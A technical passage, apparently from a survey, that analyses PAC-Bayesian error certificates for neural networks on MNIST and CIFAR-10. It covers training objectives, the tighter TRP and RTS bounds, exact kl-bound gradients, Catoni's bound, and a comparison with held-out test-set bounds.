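The comparison between objectives has a weakness that the table does not show. All these objectives bound the bounded cross-entropy, and on that loss the square-root objective did better with data-free priors. Its certificates were 17.5% for the fully connected network and 12.6% for the convolutional one, against 20.3% and 14.5% for the quadratic objective. The square-root run even minimized the quadratic objective better than the quadratic run did. At the end of training, the quadratic objective had a value of 0.241 for the fully connected network trained with the square-root objective and 0.330 for the one trained with the quadratic objective.

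The likely reason is that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues selected runs by their certificate on the error rate, not by the value of the objective. The quadratic network's empirical cross-entropy is 0.016 lower than the square-root network's, and its empirical error is 0.058 lower. Its extra KL outweighs the gain in cross-entropy but not the larger gain in error. Its 1.5-point lead may therefore be due as much to the prior scale, learning rate and momentum chosen in the search as to the shape of the objective.

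The finding that Laplace weights do about as well as Gaussian ones holds for the quadratic and square-root objectives on the convolutional network with a learnt prior. Switching to Laplace weights changed the quadratic certificate from 1.55% to 1.67% and the square-root certificate from 1.66% to 1.55%, so the quadratic objective no longer gave the lowest certificate. With data-free priors, Gaussian weights gave lower certificates for all four objectives, by 2.6 points for the quadratic objective and by about 2 to 8 points overall. Each setting has only one selected run, so it is hard to know how much of this would hold if the experiments were repeated.

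### The preprint's 2.3%

The 2019 preprint in which Rivasplata and colleagues introduced the quadratic bound reported a test error of about 1.4% and a bound of about 2.3% on MNIST, with priors centred on random initial weights and no splitting of the data. The data-free certificates in the 2021 paper, which shares two authors with the preprint, are roughly ten times as large, at 31.55% and 21.65%.

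Rounding or a different δ can't account for this. If the empirical error was also about 1.4%, a bound of 2.3% requires a K of about 0.0021. With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.025, that allows a KL of at most about 115 nats. The data-free networks of 2021 had KLs of about 8,300 nats (fully connected) and 6,200 nats (convolutional). Even a stochastic network with no training errors could have a KL of at most about 1,390 nats under a 2.3% bound.

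No explanation for the difference seems to have been published. The preprint may have used a learnt prior, since its figures of 1.4% and 2.3% fall between the two learnt-prior results of 2021. Scaling down the KL term in the certificate as well as in training could also produce figures of that size. Both explanations are guesses. The preprint may equally have used a training method that the later paper did not repeat, but that method would have had to make the KL divergence between the posterior and the prior some fifty to seventy times smaller.

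Later work supports the larger values. García-Pérez and colleagues obtained 31.5% in 2025 for a fully connected network with a data-free prior, and Wu and colleagues obtained 45.7% with a different training setup. The 2021 certificates are therefore a better data-free reference for MNIST than the 2.3% figure.

### CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained convolutional networks with 9, 13 and 15 layers and about 6, 10 and 13 million parameters. They used only learnt priors, trained on 50% or 70% of the 50,000 images. Each certificate is again followed by the stochastic network's test error in brackets.

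| Layers | Data for the prior | Quadratic | Lambda | Square-root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 50% | 30.34% (24.52%) | 37.30% (23.07%) | 29.01% (25.37%) |
| 9 | 70% | 25.02% (21.37%) | 31.28% (20.81%) | 23.77% (21.61%) |
| 13 | 50% | 22.56% (18.09%) | 27.37% (17.40%) | 21.27% (18.80%) |
| 13 | 70% | 18.32% (15.68%) | 21.77% (15.41%) | 17.58% (15.88%) |
| 15 | 50% | 21.74% (16.68%) | 27.07% (16.18%) | 19.54% (16.86%) |
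| 15 | 70% | 18.06% (14.63%) | 21.21% (14.37%) | 16.67% (14.75%) |

Giving more data to the prior helped at every depth, even though it left only 15,000 images for the bound. The quadratic certificates fell by 3.7 to 5.3 points, mainly because the prior was better. For the 9-layer network, the test error at the prior's centre fell from 25.2% to 21.7%.

Training the posterior also helped more than it did on MNIST. With the 9-layer network and an even split, the lambda objective lowered the test error by 2.1 points from the prior's 25.2%. With 15 layers and 70% of the data, the gain was about half a point, which brought the test error to 14.37%, close to the 14.13% that ordinary training reached on this architecture. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues note that deeper networks with more elaborate training do better on CIFAR-10.

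The square-root objective has the lowest certificate in all six rows, by 0.7 to 2.2 points over the quadratic objective. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues attribute this to true losses above 0.25, where Pinsker's inequality is tighter, but the cross-entropy minimised in training was far lower. The KL values suggest a different explanation. In the last row, KL/n was 0.0003 for the square-root network and 0.0028 for the quadratic one. The quadratic network moved further from the prior, but its empirical error was only 0.35 points lower, which was not enough to offset the larger KL.

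The CIFAR-10 certificates seem to have the same flaw as the MNIST certificates with learnt priors. They fit the printed errors and KLs well if the confidence term used all 50,000 images, and poorly if it used only the images left after training the prior. For the 15-layer network with 70% of the data in the prior, 15,000 images are left, so n should be 15,000. Correcting the confidence term raises the quadratic certificate from 18.06% to 18.2% and the square-root certificate from 16.67% to 17.1%. If the printed KL/n was also divided by 50,000, they rise to 20.6% and 17.6%, and the gap between the two certificates widens. The correction is larger than on MNIST because fewer images are left for the bound.

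Larger networks did not have larger KLs. From 9 to 13 layers, the number of parameters grew by two thirds, while KL/n for the quadratic objective with an even split fell from 0.0089 to 0.0042. At 15 layers it was 0.0053. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues suggest that weight updates may have smaller norms in a higher-dimensional space. A better prior may also leave the posterior with less to correct.

Drawing the weights at random barely changed the test error on CIFAR-10. With 15 layers, 70% of the data used to learn the prior, and the quadratic objective, the error was 14.63% for the stochastic network, 14.69% for the network at the posterior's mean and 14.49% for a majority vote of 100 sampled networks. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues contrast this with MNIST, where the stochastic network was noticeably worse, and suggest that training on CIFAR-10 found a wide region of similarly good weights. The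 prior is a simpler explanation, because the large gaps on MNIST occur with data-free priors and every CIFAR-10 network had a learnt prior. With a learnt prior, the convolutional MNIST network had errors of 1.04%, 1.05% and 1.04% for the same three kinds of prediction.

### Certificates as a guide to model selection

All of the more than 600 runs that tested selection by certificate used the same convolutional architecture. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also varied the number and width of the layers in a fully connected network while keeping the training settings fixed. Again, networks with lower certificates tended to have lower test errors. The main results on MNIST fit this pattern, since the convolutional network had both a lower certificate and a lower test error than the fully connected one for every combination of objective and prior.

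These comparisons hold the training objective fixed. Across objectives, the certificate can be a poor guide to accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with 15 layers and 70% of the data used for the prior, Bayes by Backprop had a certificate of 55.72% and a test error of 14.13%, while the square-root objective had a certificate of 16.67% and a test error of 14.75%. Choosing by certificate would give the less accurate network, though with a far better guarantee. The certificate depends on both the empirical error and K, so when K varies much more than the error does, the ranking mostly reflects differences in K.

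The same effect distorts the tuning of Bayes by Backprop, which always selected the largest KL coefficient. With a much smaller coefficient, the convolutional MNIST network with a data-free prior had a test error of 1.07% instead of 1.54%, but its certificate rose from 36.45% to 49.74%. The test errors in the MNIST table therefore understate how accurate Bayes by Backprop can be when it is tuned on a validation set.

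Self-certified learning uses all the data both to train a predictor and to certify its risk. A researcher who can use the certificate both to choose the settings and to guarantee the result needs neither a validation set nor a test set. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues call their methods promising examples of self-certified learning but do not claim to have achieved it. That claim, they write, would require testing one training method across a wide range of data sets and architectures, or working out in theory for which problems it is guaranteed to give tight certificates. Their own experiments cover two image data sets. In every case where the certificate came close to the test error, at least half of the data had been used to build the prior and so could not be used to compute the certificate.

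## Tighter inequalities and direct optimisation of the bound

The certificate comes from kl inversion whichever objective trained the network, so a tighter closed-form bound can change it only by leading training to a different network. In October 2025, García-Pérez and colleagues released a preprint with two tighter closed-form bounds, a way to train on the PAC-Bayes-kl bound itself, and a way to aim training at the error rate instead of the cross-entropy. *Advances in PAC-Bayesian certification of deep neural networks* (García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernandez and Shawe-Taylor, 2026) is a revision of that work for a conference in August 2026. The experimental figures below come from the preprint.

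### Two tighter closed forms

Both forms follow from the integral that gave Pinsker's inequality and its refinement:

kl(p‖q) = ∫ (t − p)/(t(1 − t)) dt, taken from p to q.

The quadratic bound replaces t(1 − t) with q, which ignores the factor 1 − t altogether. But t is never below p, so 1 − t is at most 1 − p, and t(1 − t) is at most q(1 − p). This gives

kl(p‖q) ≥ (q − p)²/(2q(1 − p)).

It is the refined inequality with an extra factor of 1 − p in the denominator, so the rest of the derivation goes through with K(1 − p) in place of K:

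R ≤ (√(p + K(1 − p)/2) + √(K(1 − p)/2))².

García-Pérez and colleagues call this the Tighter Refined Pinsker (TRP) bound. It is never above the quadratic bound, and it improves on it most when p is large.

Their other form improves on the bound that Tolstikhin and Seldin published in 2013, p + 2K + √(2pK), by removing one K:

R ≤ p + K + √(2pK).

They call it the Refined Tolstikhin-Seldin (RTS) bound. To derive it, replace only the factor 1 − t with 1 and integrate exactly, which gives

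kl(p‖q) ≥ q − p − p·log(q/p).

This still has no closed-form solution for q. However, p + p·log(q/p) is at most √(2pq − p²). The two sides are equal at q = p, and from there the right side grows at least as fast, because 2pq − p² never exceeds q². Hence

kl(p‖q) ≥ q − √(2pq − p²).

The right side increases with q and reaches K at q = p + K + √(2pK). At that value, 2pq − p² = (p + √(2pK))², so subtracting its square root from q leaves K.

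At p = 0.02 and K = 0.01, Tolstikhin and Seldin's bound is 0.0600, the quadratic bound is 0.0524, TRP is 0.0519 and RTS is 0.0500. Exact kl inversion gives 0.0465, so the gap between RTS and the exact value is about 40% smaller than the quadratic bound's gap. With no empirical errors, RTS equals K, which is close to the exact value when K is small, while the quadratic bound and TRP equal 2K.

### Which form is tightest where

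RTS and TRP are always at least as tight as the quadratic bound, so the remaining candidates are RTS, TRP and the square-root bound. The square-root bound is still the best of the three when K is large and errors are not too frequent.

TRP is tighter than RTS when K is below 2p²/(1 − 2√(p(1 − p))), or for every K if p is at least one half. RTS is tighter than the square-root bound when p is below 1/4 and K is below (1 − 2√p)²/2. TRP is tighter than the square-root bound when TRP's own value is below 1/(4(1 − p)). Together these conditions give the following map:

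| Empirical risk | TRP tightest | RTS tightest | Square-root tightest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | K below 0.0011 | K from 0.0011 to 0.257 | K above 0.257 |
| 5% | K below 0.0089 | K from 0.0089 to 0.153 | K above 0.153 |
| 10% | K below 0.050 | K from 0.050 to 0.068 | K above 0.068 |
| 20% | K below 0.025 | never | K above 0.025 |
| 30% | K below 0.0065 | never | K above 0.0065 |
| 80% | always | never | never |

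RTS is never the tightest bound once the empirical risk passes about 10.7%. TRP is the tightest at very small K because it has the correct variance term, p(1 − p). As K shrinks, TRP and the exact limit both approach p + √(2p(1 − p)K), whereas RTS and the quadratic bound approach p + √(2pK). For a digit classifier with a learnt prior, where p is 2% and K is about 0.001, TRP and RTS are almost equal.

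### Gradients through the exact bound

Training needs the derivative of the limit, and binary kl has no closed-form inverse. That turns out not to matter. Let q be the exact limit, so that kl(p‖q) = K. When a training step changes p and K slightly, q has to change so that the equation still holds, and this determines its rate of change. The implicit function theorem is the general statement of this argument. The result is

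gradient of q = [D × (gradient of p) + (gradient of K)] × q(1 − q)/(q − p),

where D = log(q/(1 − q)) − log(p/(1 − p)) is the difference in log-odds between the limit and the empirical risk. At each step, the program finds q by bisection, computes D, and passes the two gradients on to ordinary backpropagation. It never has to differentiate the bisection.

García-Pérez and colleagues trace the idea to a 2009 paper on linear classifiers by Germain and co-authors. Several later papers used it, although García-Pérez and colleagues write that later work seems to have overlooked it. Reeb and co-authors derived both partial derivatives in *Learning Gaussian Processes by Minimizing PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds* (2018) and trained Gaussian processes, a kind of non-parametric model, directly on the exact bound. *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2021)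 gives the same derivatives with instructions for the PyTorch software library, and *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers* (2024) applies them to algorithms that learn to solve optimisation problems. The preprint's abstract lists implicit differentiation among four contributions, but the conference abstract lists only three and omits it.

Dziugaite and Roy preferred Pinsker's inequality in 2017 because the exact limit is nearly flat close to 1 when K is large, so training may stall, as Foong and co-authors recall in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021). For p = 0.5 and K = 3, the exact limit rises by 0.0012 per unit of K, compared with 0.20 for the square-root bound. The square-root bound is vacuous there, but its gradient is still large enough for training. A run that starts at the prior avoids this problem because K is tiny there.

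### The weight on the KL

The direction of training depends only on the ratio of the weights on the gradients of p and K. A closed-form bound can be close in value to the exact bound and still have the wrong ratio. Below, "the weight on K" means the weight on K divided by the weight on p. For the exact bound it is 1/D, the reciprocal of the log-odds difference. For the square-root bound it is 1/√(8K), regardless of the empirical risk. The table compares all five objectives in three situations: a typical CIFAR-10 run with a learnt prior, the end of an MNIST run with a data-free prior, and the start of a CIFAR-10 run, when the network misclassifies 90% of the images.

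| Objective | p = 0.06, K = 0.001 | p = 0.05, K = 0.065 | p = 0.9, K = 0.0002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root | 11.2 | 1.39 | 25 |
| Quadratic | 6.0 | 1.30 | 48 |
| TRP | 5.8 | 1.36 | 16 |
| RTS | 5.9 | 0.90 | 48 |
| Exact | 5.5 | 0.75 | 15 |

The middle column supports the warning about numerical closeness. TRP is tighter than the quadratic bound at p = 0.05 and K = 0.065, but its weight on K is further from the exact weight.

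RTS gives K a weight of 0.90 against the exact 0.75 when p = 0.05 and K = 0.065, the values from García-Pérez and colleagues' own RTS run on MNIST. It therefore overweights K there, though less than the quadratic bound does. This contradicts the remark in their preprint that the quadratic objective overestimates the weight on K while RTS underestimates it, so that RTS in effect applies KL attenuation. RTS underweights K only when K is more than about nine times the empirical risk, which is far from the conditions of that run.

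The left column is relevant to the CIFAR-10 results of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, where the square-root objective produced the lowest certificates even though the cross-entropy ended between 0.05 and 0.09, far below 1/4. At such values the quadratic objective weights K nearly correctly, while the square-root objective gives it about twice the right weight. If training had found the minimum of each objective, the quadratic networks should have had the lower certificates, at least for cross-entropy.

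The published losses and KLs are enough to compute the quadratic bound on the cross-entropy for every network. In all six comparisons, this bound is 0.5 to 1.7 percentage points lower for the network trained with the square-root objective than for the one trained with the quadratic objective. The quadratic runs moved too far from the prior to minimise their own objective, and the square-root objective's excessive penalty happened to keep the other runs from doing the same.

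One possible cause, though at best a partial one, is a mismatch between training and certification. The posterior trains on all 50,000 images, so the training objective divides the KL by 50,000. The certificate should divide it by the number of images the prior did not see, which is 15,000 when the prior gets 70% of the data. At p = 0.06 and a training K of 0.001, matching the exact bound on those 15,000 images would take a weight of about 10 on the training K. The square-root objective's weight of 11.2 is close to that, while the quadratic objective's 6.0 is well short. With an even split, however, the required weight falls to about 8, which is nearer to the quadratic objective's, and the square-root networks still did better. It is also unclear from the printed figures whether the published certificates divide the KL by the smaller number, and the mismatch affects them only if they do.

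### MNIST with a data-free prior

García-Pérez and colleagues used three objectives to train a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 600 units. The loss was bounded cross-entropy, and the priors were data-free.

| Objective | KL/n | Empirical cross-entropy | Empirical error | Certificate, cross-entropy | Certificate, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.033 | 0.082 | 30.1% | 0.171 | 42.5% |
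| RTS | 0.065 | 0.050 | 17.4% | 0.167 | 33.5% |
| Exact | 0.052 | 0.058 | 20.7% | 0.165 | 35.6% |

The exact objective gives the best certificate on cross-entropy, the loss that the objectives bound, but the certificates differ by at most 0.006. The differences are large on the error rate, where RTS does better than the exact bound.

RTS overweights K at that point, so the underweighting suggested in the preprint cannot explain the larger KL of the RTS network. The RTS bound on the cross-entropy is 0.196 for the network trained with RTS, 0.189 for the one trained with the quadratic objective and 0.188 for the one trained with the exact bound, so the RTS network is the worst of the three at minimising RTS. Perhaps the runs used different prior scales, since the researchers tried standard deviations between 0.02 and 0.08, or perhaps the RTS run had not converged after 100 epochs. Whatever the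 reason, the RTS run moved the posterior further than minimising the objective required, and this lowered the error rate.

The baseline is also weak, since Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had reached 31.55% with the quadratic objective in 2021. Their network ended with a much higher value of that objective, 0.330 instead of 0.196, because their search for settings favoured runs with fewer errors over runs with a lower objective. Tuning the KL coefficient, which brought all three newer objectives to 31.5%, had a similar effect and raised KL/n to between 0.107 and 0.117. The choice of closed form seems to matter little when the weight on K can be set in some other way.

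### Aiming at the error rate

The right weight on K depends on which loss the certificate covers. Suppose the error rate is roughly m times the bounded cross-entropy throughout training. A small drop in cross-entropy then lowers the error rate by m times as much, so it justifies a larger increase in KL when the certificate covers the error rate than when it covers the cross-entropy.

García-Pérez and colleagues compute p, q and D from the error rate, since this step needs no derivatives. They replace the missing gradient of the error rate with m times the gradient of the cross-entropy. They estimate m during training as a running average of the error rate divided by a running average of the cross-entropy.

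For the network trained on the exact bound in the table above, m is 0.207/0.058, or about 3.6. The exact bound on the cross-entropy gives K a weight of 0.86 at that point. For the error rate, D is 0.75, so K has a weight of 1.34 relative to the error rate and 1.34/3.6, or about 0.38, relative to the cross-entropy. Training on cross-entropy alone therefore penalises K more than twice as heavily as a certificate on the error rate warrants.

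With the correction, the exact objective's KL/n rose from 0.052 to 0.136. Its error certificate fell from 35.6% to 32.5%, while its cross-entropy certificate worsened from 0.165 to 0.205. The corrected RTS and quadratic objectives gave error certificates of 32.9% and 34.5%. These are averages over ten random seeds. Two standard deviations was about 0.5 points for the exact and RTS objectives, so the 0.4-point gap between them is within the variation across seeds. For the quadratic objective it was 2.1 points. The exact objective still gives an error certificate one point higher than the 31.5% obtained with a tuned coefficient, but it does not require a separate search for that coefficient.

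The conference abstract says the method optimises the bound directly on the 0-1 loss "instead of resourcing to a surrogate". That is too strong, since the cross-entropy still determines how the loss changes with each weight, and the correction only rescales it. An earlier paper, *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (Clerico, Deligiannidis and Doucet, 2022), does without a surrogate by using gradient descent to optimise the bound on the misclassification error itself. It reports better results than the PAC-Bayesian training methods available at the time.

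By the chain rule, m should strictly be the slope of the error rate against the cross-entropy, not their ratio. The two are equal if the relationship is a straight line through the origin. The ratio is a good approximation for the three MNIST networks above, where the slope between the quadratic and RTS runs is about 4.0 and the ratios are 3.5 to 3.7. It looks much worse on CIFAR-10 with a learnt prior. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained 15-layer networks with the quadratic and square-root objectives, using 70% of the data for the prior. Between these networks, the cross-entropy differs by 0.0063 and the error rate by 0.0035, which gives a slope of about 0.6, while the ratio is about 2.5. This slope is only a rough estimate because the networks came from separate runs, but it suggests that training the posterior mostly changed the network's confidence and left most of its predicted labels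 unchanged. Using the ratio as m would then set the weight on K several times too low.

### CIFAR-10 with a data-free prior

For CIFAR-10, García-Pérez and colleagues used small convolutional networks and the corrected objectives. The table gives the error-rate certificates, with two standard deviations over ten seeds.

| Network | Quadratic | RTS | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, 9,946 parameters | 84.1% ± 10.1 | 74.5% ± 1.1 | 73.8% ± 0.7 |
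| 4 layers, 315,722 parameters | 82.3% ± 2.3 | 77.3% ± 0.7 | 75.8% ± 0.5 |
| 5 layers, 12,266 parameters | above 90% | above 90% | 75.6% ± 0.6 |

Random guessing gives an error of 90%, so these certificates are only barely informative. The networks are also poor classifiers, and even those trained on the exact bound had empirical error rates of up to about 60%. Larger networks ended with a KL of zero and a vacuous bound.

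The five-layer network is the clearest case for training on the exact bound. With the quadratic and RTS objectives, its posterior never left the prior. The last column of the table of weights suggests why. An untrained network has an error rate of about 0.9, and a Bernoulli variable with that mean has variance 0.09. The quadratic and RTS bounds use 0.9 instead of this variance, which gives K about three times the weight it should have when the posterior has to start moving. TRP keeps the factor 1 − p, and its weight of 16 is close to the exact bound's 15. It might have trained this network without implicit differentiation, but the reported experiments don't include TRP as a training objective.

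The preprint's abstract claims "the first non-vacuous generalization bounds on CIFAR-10 for neural networks". That can't be right as worded, because Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had already certified an error of 16.67% in 2021 with a learnt prior. The conference abstract narrows the claim to the first bounds on the 0-1 loss that are not data-dependent.

The narrower claim is also wrong. In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) had already obtained an error bound of 58.2% on CIFAR-10 with a data-free prior, by compressing the trained network to a short description. They had also claimed to be first. Their bound holds with 95% confidence and is more than 15 points below the best one in the table. When Lotfi and colleagues ran the 2021 training method on CIFAR-10 with a data-free prior, they got a bound of 89.9%, no better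 than guessing. García-Pérez and colleagues can fairly claim a clear improvement on that 89.9% for networks with Gaussian weights trained by gradient descent on a PAC-Bayes bound.

### Catoni's bound

All the forms so far are relaxations of the PAC-Bayes-kl bound, so none of them can beat it. Catoni's bound, from 2007, can. One picks a number C > 0 before seeing the data. Then, except with probability δ, every posterior satisfies

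R ≤ [1 − exp(−Cp − (KL + log(1/δ))/n)]/(1 − e<sup>−C</sup>).

The confidence term in Catoni's bound is log(1/δ) instead of log(2√n/δ). The 2√n in the binary kl bound comes from a step of the proof that bounds an average of exponentials. Catoni's proof uses the average of exp(−C × number of errors), which for a fixed network with risk R(w) is exactly (1 − R(w) + R(w)e<sup>−C</sup>)<sup>n</sup>. Dividing by this quantity makes the average exactly 1, so no such factor enters the confidence term.

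The drawback is that C has to be fixed in advance. In the earlier illustration, with 60,000 examples, an empirical risk of 2%, a KL of 600 nats and δ = 0.05, the PAC-Bayes-kl bound is 4.68%. Catoni's bound is 6.14% for C = 0.3, 4.66% for C = 0.87, 4.68% for C = 1 and 5.65% for C = 2. The best C is D, the log-odds difference from the exact gradient, which is unknown before training. A researcher could try 100 values of C and take a union bound over them. This adds log 100, or 4.6 nats, to the numerator, slightly less than the 6.2 nats that log(2√n) adds in the PAC-Bayes-kl bound, and both are negligible next to a KL of 600 nats.

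Foong and co-authors studied how much the bound could improve if binary kl were replaced with another convex function of the empirical and true risk. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* concludes that, for a fixed data set, no such function gives a tighter bound than Catoni's with the best C for that data set. With that C, Catoni's bound is the kl inversion with log(1/δ) in place of log(2√n/δ). Replacing binary kl can therefore remove at most log(2√n)/n from K, which is 0.0001 on MNIST.

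The choice of bound matters more with few examples. For 30 examples, no empirical errors, a KL of 1 nat and δ = 0.1, the PAC-Bayes-kl bound is 17.3%, while Catoni's bound approaches 10.4% as C grows. At this sample size and confidence level, Foong and co-authors searched numerically over convex functions, represented by a small neural network. The results suggest that other functions can match the best Catoni bound but not beat it.

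Catoni's bound is also common in work on large networks. Lotfi and colleagues use it, and so does *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018). It is a very simple training objective, because for a fixed C, minimising it means minimising p + KL/(Cn), which is the same as running Bayes by Backprop on a bounded loss with η = 1/C. The weight on K stays at 1/C throughout training, whereas the exact bound's weight falls from over 10 to below 1 in a typical data-free run.

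### Betting arguments and other divergences

Jang and co-authors (2023) derive PAC-Bayes bounds from a gambling game. To test whether a network's risk could be R, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets, before each example, on whether the loss will be below R. Each example multiplies the money by 1 + b(loss − R), where b is the size and direction of the bet. If R is the true risk, the game is fair and the expected amount stays at 1, so the gambler ends with more than 1/δ with probability at most δ. Such a result is therefore evidence against R. The change of measure then extends the argument from one network to every posterior.

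For the 0-1 loss, the best constant bet in hindsight turns an initial unit of money into exp(n·kl(p‖R)), which is the quantity in the PAC-Bayes-kl bound. The gambler doesn't know that bet in advance, and spreading the money over many bets reduces the logarithm of the final wealth by about ½ log n, which is close to the log(2√n) term in the PAC-Bayes-kl bound. Betting therefore does little to tighten certificates on the error rate.

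The gain comes from losses strictly between 0 and 1, because binary kl treats every loss as if it were either 0 or 1. Suppose a network has a loss of exactly 0.25 on every example. With K = 0.0232, the kl inversion allows a risk of up to 0.35, the same as for a network that fails completely on a quarter of the examples. The best constant bet uses the lack of variation to rule out any risk above 0.267, ignoring the penalty for not knowing that bet in advance. Bounded cross-entropy also takes values between 0 and 1, so its certificates could shrink. Jang and co-authors also show that their bound implies the PAC-Bayes-kl bound and holds at all sample sizes simultaneously, so a researcher may keep adding data and stop at any point.

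The KL enters the bound through the change of measure. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (Liu, Fan and Gündüz, 2026) proposes new inequalities for that step. Kuzborskij and co-authors (2024) had already replaced the KL with a divergence that is at most √(KL × TV), up to logarithmic factors, where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the prior and the posterior give to any one event. Because TV is at most 1, √(KL × TV) is never larger than the √KL it replaces in a square-root bound.

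The improvement is large when the posterior mostly coincides with the prior. If the posterior samples from the prior 99% of the time, and otherwise from a region with prior probability e<sup>−1000</sup>, the KL is about 10 nats but the total variation is only 0.01, so the new term is about a tenth of the old one. Trained networks rarely have posteriors of this kind. For the fully connected MNIST network with a learnt prior and the quadratic objective, the KL is about 30 nats. A Gaussian posterior whose means have shifted enough to give that KL already has a total variation above 0.999.

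## Whether the certificate beats a bound from held-out data

Every 2021 certificate that came close to the test error relied on a learnt prior, which requires withholding some examples from the prior's training. A researcher could instead take the ordinary network at the prior's centre, count its errors on the withheld examples, and apply a bound for a single fixed predictor. This needs no posterior, random weights or KL term. If it gives a lower limit on the error than the PAC-Bayes certificate, using PAC-Bayes has made the guarantee worse.

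García-Pérez and colleagues raise this objection about CIFAR-10, writing that using a learnt prior there "becomes equivalent to a train-test split pipeline" with added complexity. They cite the 2021 experiments, where they say the posteriors hardly diverged from the priors and performed no better.

That description is fair for the runs with the lowest certificates, but not for those with the lambda objective. In the 15-layer run with the square-root objective and 70% of the data used for the prior, the KL was between 5 and 15 nats for a network of 13 million weights. With 9 layers and an even split, the lambda posterior had a KL of at least 1,500 nats, and its test error was 2.1 points below the prior's.

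### Two bounds for a fixed network

If a network has risk R and is tested on n independent examples that were not used to train or select it, its number of errors follows a binomial distribution. When it makes k errors, the exact held-out bound is the largest R for which the probability of k or fewer errors is at least δ. The bound falls below the true risk only when k is so small that a network with that risk would make k or fewer errors with probability below δ, which happens with probability at most δ. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* calls this the binomial tail bound and notes that it is tight among test-set bounds for the 0-1 loss.

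A looser version resembles the PAC-Bayes-kl bound. For any s > 0, Markov's inequality applied to exp(−s × number of errors) gives

probability of k or fewer errors ≤ e<sup>sk</sup>(1 − R + Re<sup>−s</sup>)<sup>n</sup>.

Write p for k/n, and suppose that R is larger than p. The best s is the difference in log-odds between R and p, and with it the right side becomes exp(−n·kl(p‖R)). Any R that makes this smaller than δ is ruled out, so except with probability δ,

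kl(p‖R) ≤ log(1/δ)/n.

This is the Chernoff test-set bound, which is the PAC-Bayes-kl bound with the KL set to zero and the factor 2√n removed from the logarithm. The same inversion routine computes it, as `invert(p, log(1/δ)/n)`.

Both versions cover the fixed network that people would use, and both need only one pass over the withheld examples. For an MNIST network with 30,000 withheld images, that means 30,000 predictions, compared with 4.5 billion for the 2021 procedure.

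### The comparison on the 2021 networks

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues report each prior network's error on the test set but not on the withheld examples. The table substitutes the test error, so its held-out bounds are illustrations, not published results. They use the Chernoff version with δ = 0.035 to match the certificates' 96.5% confidence. The last column gives the lowest published certificate among the PAC-Bayes objectives.

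| Network | Data for the prior | Examples withheld | Prior's test error | Held-out bound | Lowest certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 50% | 30,000 | 2.02% | 2.2% | 2.79% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 50% | 30,000 | 1.04% | 1.2% | 1.55% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers | 50% | 25,000 | 25.18% | 25.9% | 29.01% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers | 70% | 15,000 | 21.69% | 22.6% | 23.77% |
| CIFAR-10, 13 layers | 50% | 25,000 | 19.14% | 19.8% | 21.27% |
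| CIFAR-10, 13 layers | 70% | 15,000 | 15.87% | 16.7% | 17.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 50% | 25,000 | 16.88% | 17.5% | 19.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 70% | 15,000 | 14.90% | 15.7% | 16.67% |

The held-out bound is lower in all eight rows. The exact binomial version would lower it a little further, to about 1.15% for the convolutional MNIST network and 15.4% for the last row.

Using the test error probably makes the held-out bound look too low, though. The convolutional MNIST posterior is almost identical to its prior, and its published empirical error is 1.27%, or about 1.18% without what appears to be an allowance for sampling. If the prior network also misclassified 1.18% of the withheld images, the held-out bound would be 1.35%. The same adjustment gives 15.9% for the last row. Both bounds are still below the published certificates, but by less than in the table.

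On MNIST, three changes separate the held-out bound of 1.35% from the PAC-Bayes certificate. Replacing log(1/0.035) with the PAC-Bayes term log(2√n/0.025) raises the bound to 1.47%, adding a KL of 3 nats raises it to 1.52%, and allowing for sampling raises it to 1.62%. (The published figure is 1.55%, apparently because its confidence term uses 60,000 examples, whereas the bound as Clerico and colleagues write it uses only the 30,000 withheld ones.) More computing time would remove most of the sampling allowance, but the confidence term would remain even if the posterior equalled the prior.

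Dziugaite and colleagues found a similar gap with a ResNet20, a 20-layer convolutional network, which they trained on CIFAR-10 by minimising a PAC-Bayes bound with a learnt prior. The best posterior had an error of about 20% and a bound of about 23%, while ordinary training of the same architecture gave an error of around 16%. If an ordinary ResNet20 trained on 90% of the images had a 16% error on the other 5,000, its held-out bound at the same 95% confidence would be 17.3%.

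### Whether the posterior earns its KL

The held-out bound covers only the prior network, while the posterior also learns from the withheld examples. On CIFAR-10, the lambda objective lowered the posterior's test error below the prior's in all six settings, by between 0.5 and 2.1 points.

This improvement doesn't appear in the certificates. The 9-layer lambda network with an even split had the largest gain, but its certificate was 37.3%, compared with a held-out bound of 25.9% for its prior. With an empirical error of 21.1% and 25,000 examples in the bound, the network would have needed a KL of no more than about 150 nats to get a certificate below 25.9%, and its actual KL was at least ten times that.

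Ordinary training also made better use of extra data. Moving 10,000 of the withheld images to the prior's training set reduced the 9-layer prior's error by 3.5 points, whereas the lambda posterior gained 2.1 points from all 25,000. The remaining 15,000 images are enough for a held-out bound of 22.6%.

This reply is therefore right about accuracy but wrong about guarantees, at least for these networks. The prior network with its held-out bound is the better choice for someone who needs a low guaranteed limit on the error rate, though someone who cares mainly about the error rate itself may still prefer the lambda posterior.

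A researcher who has already built a learnt prior can compute both the PAC-Bayes certificate and the held-out bound, and keep whichever is smaller. The union bound allows this if each gets half of the failure probability, which adds log 2 to the logarithm in each. With 15,000 held-out examples, this increases K by 0.00005.

### Choosing among many networks

The PAC-Bayes bound also lets a researcher compare any number of posteriors on the withheld examples, whereas a held-out bound covers one network, fixed in advance.

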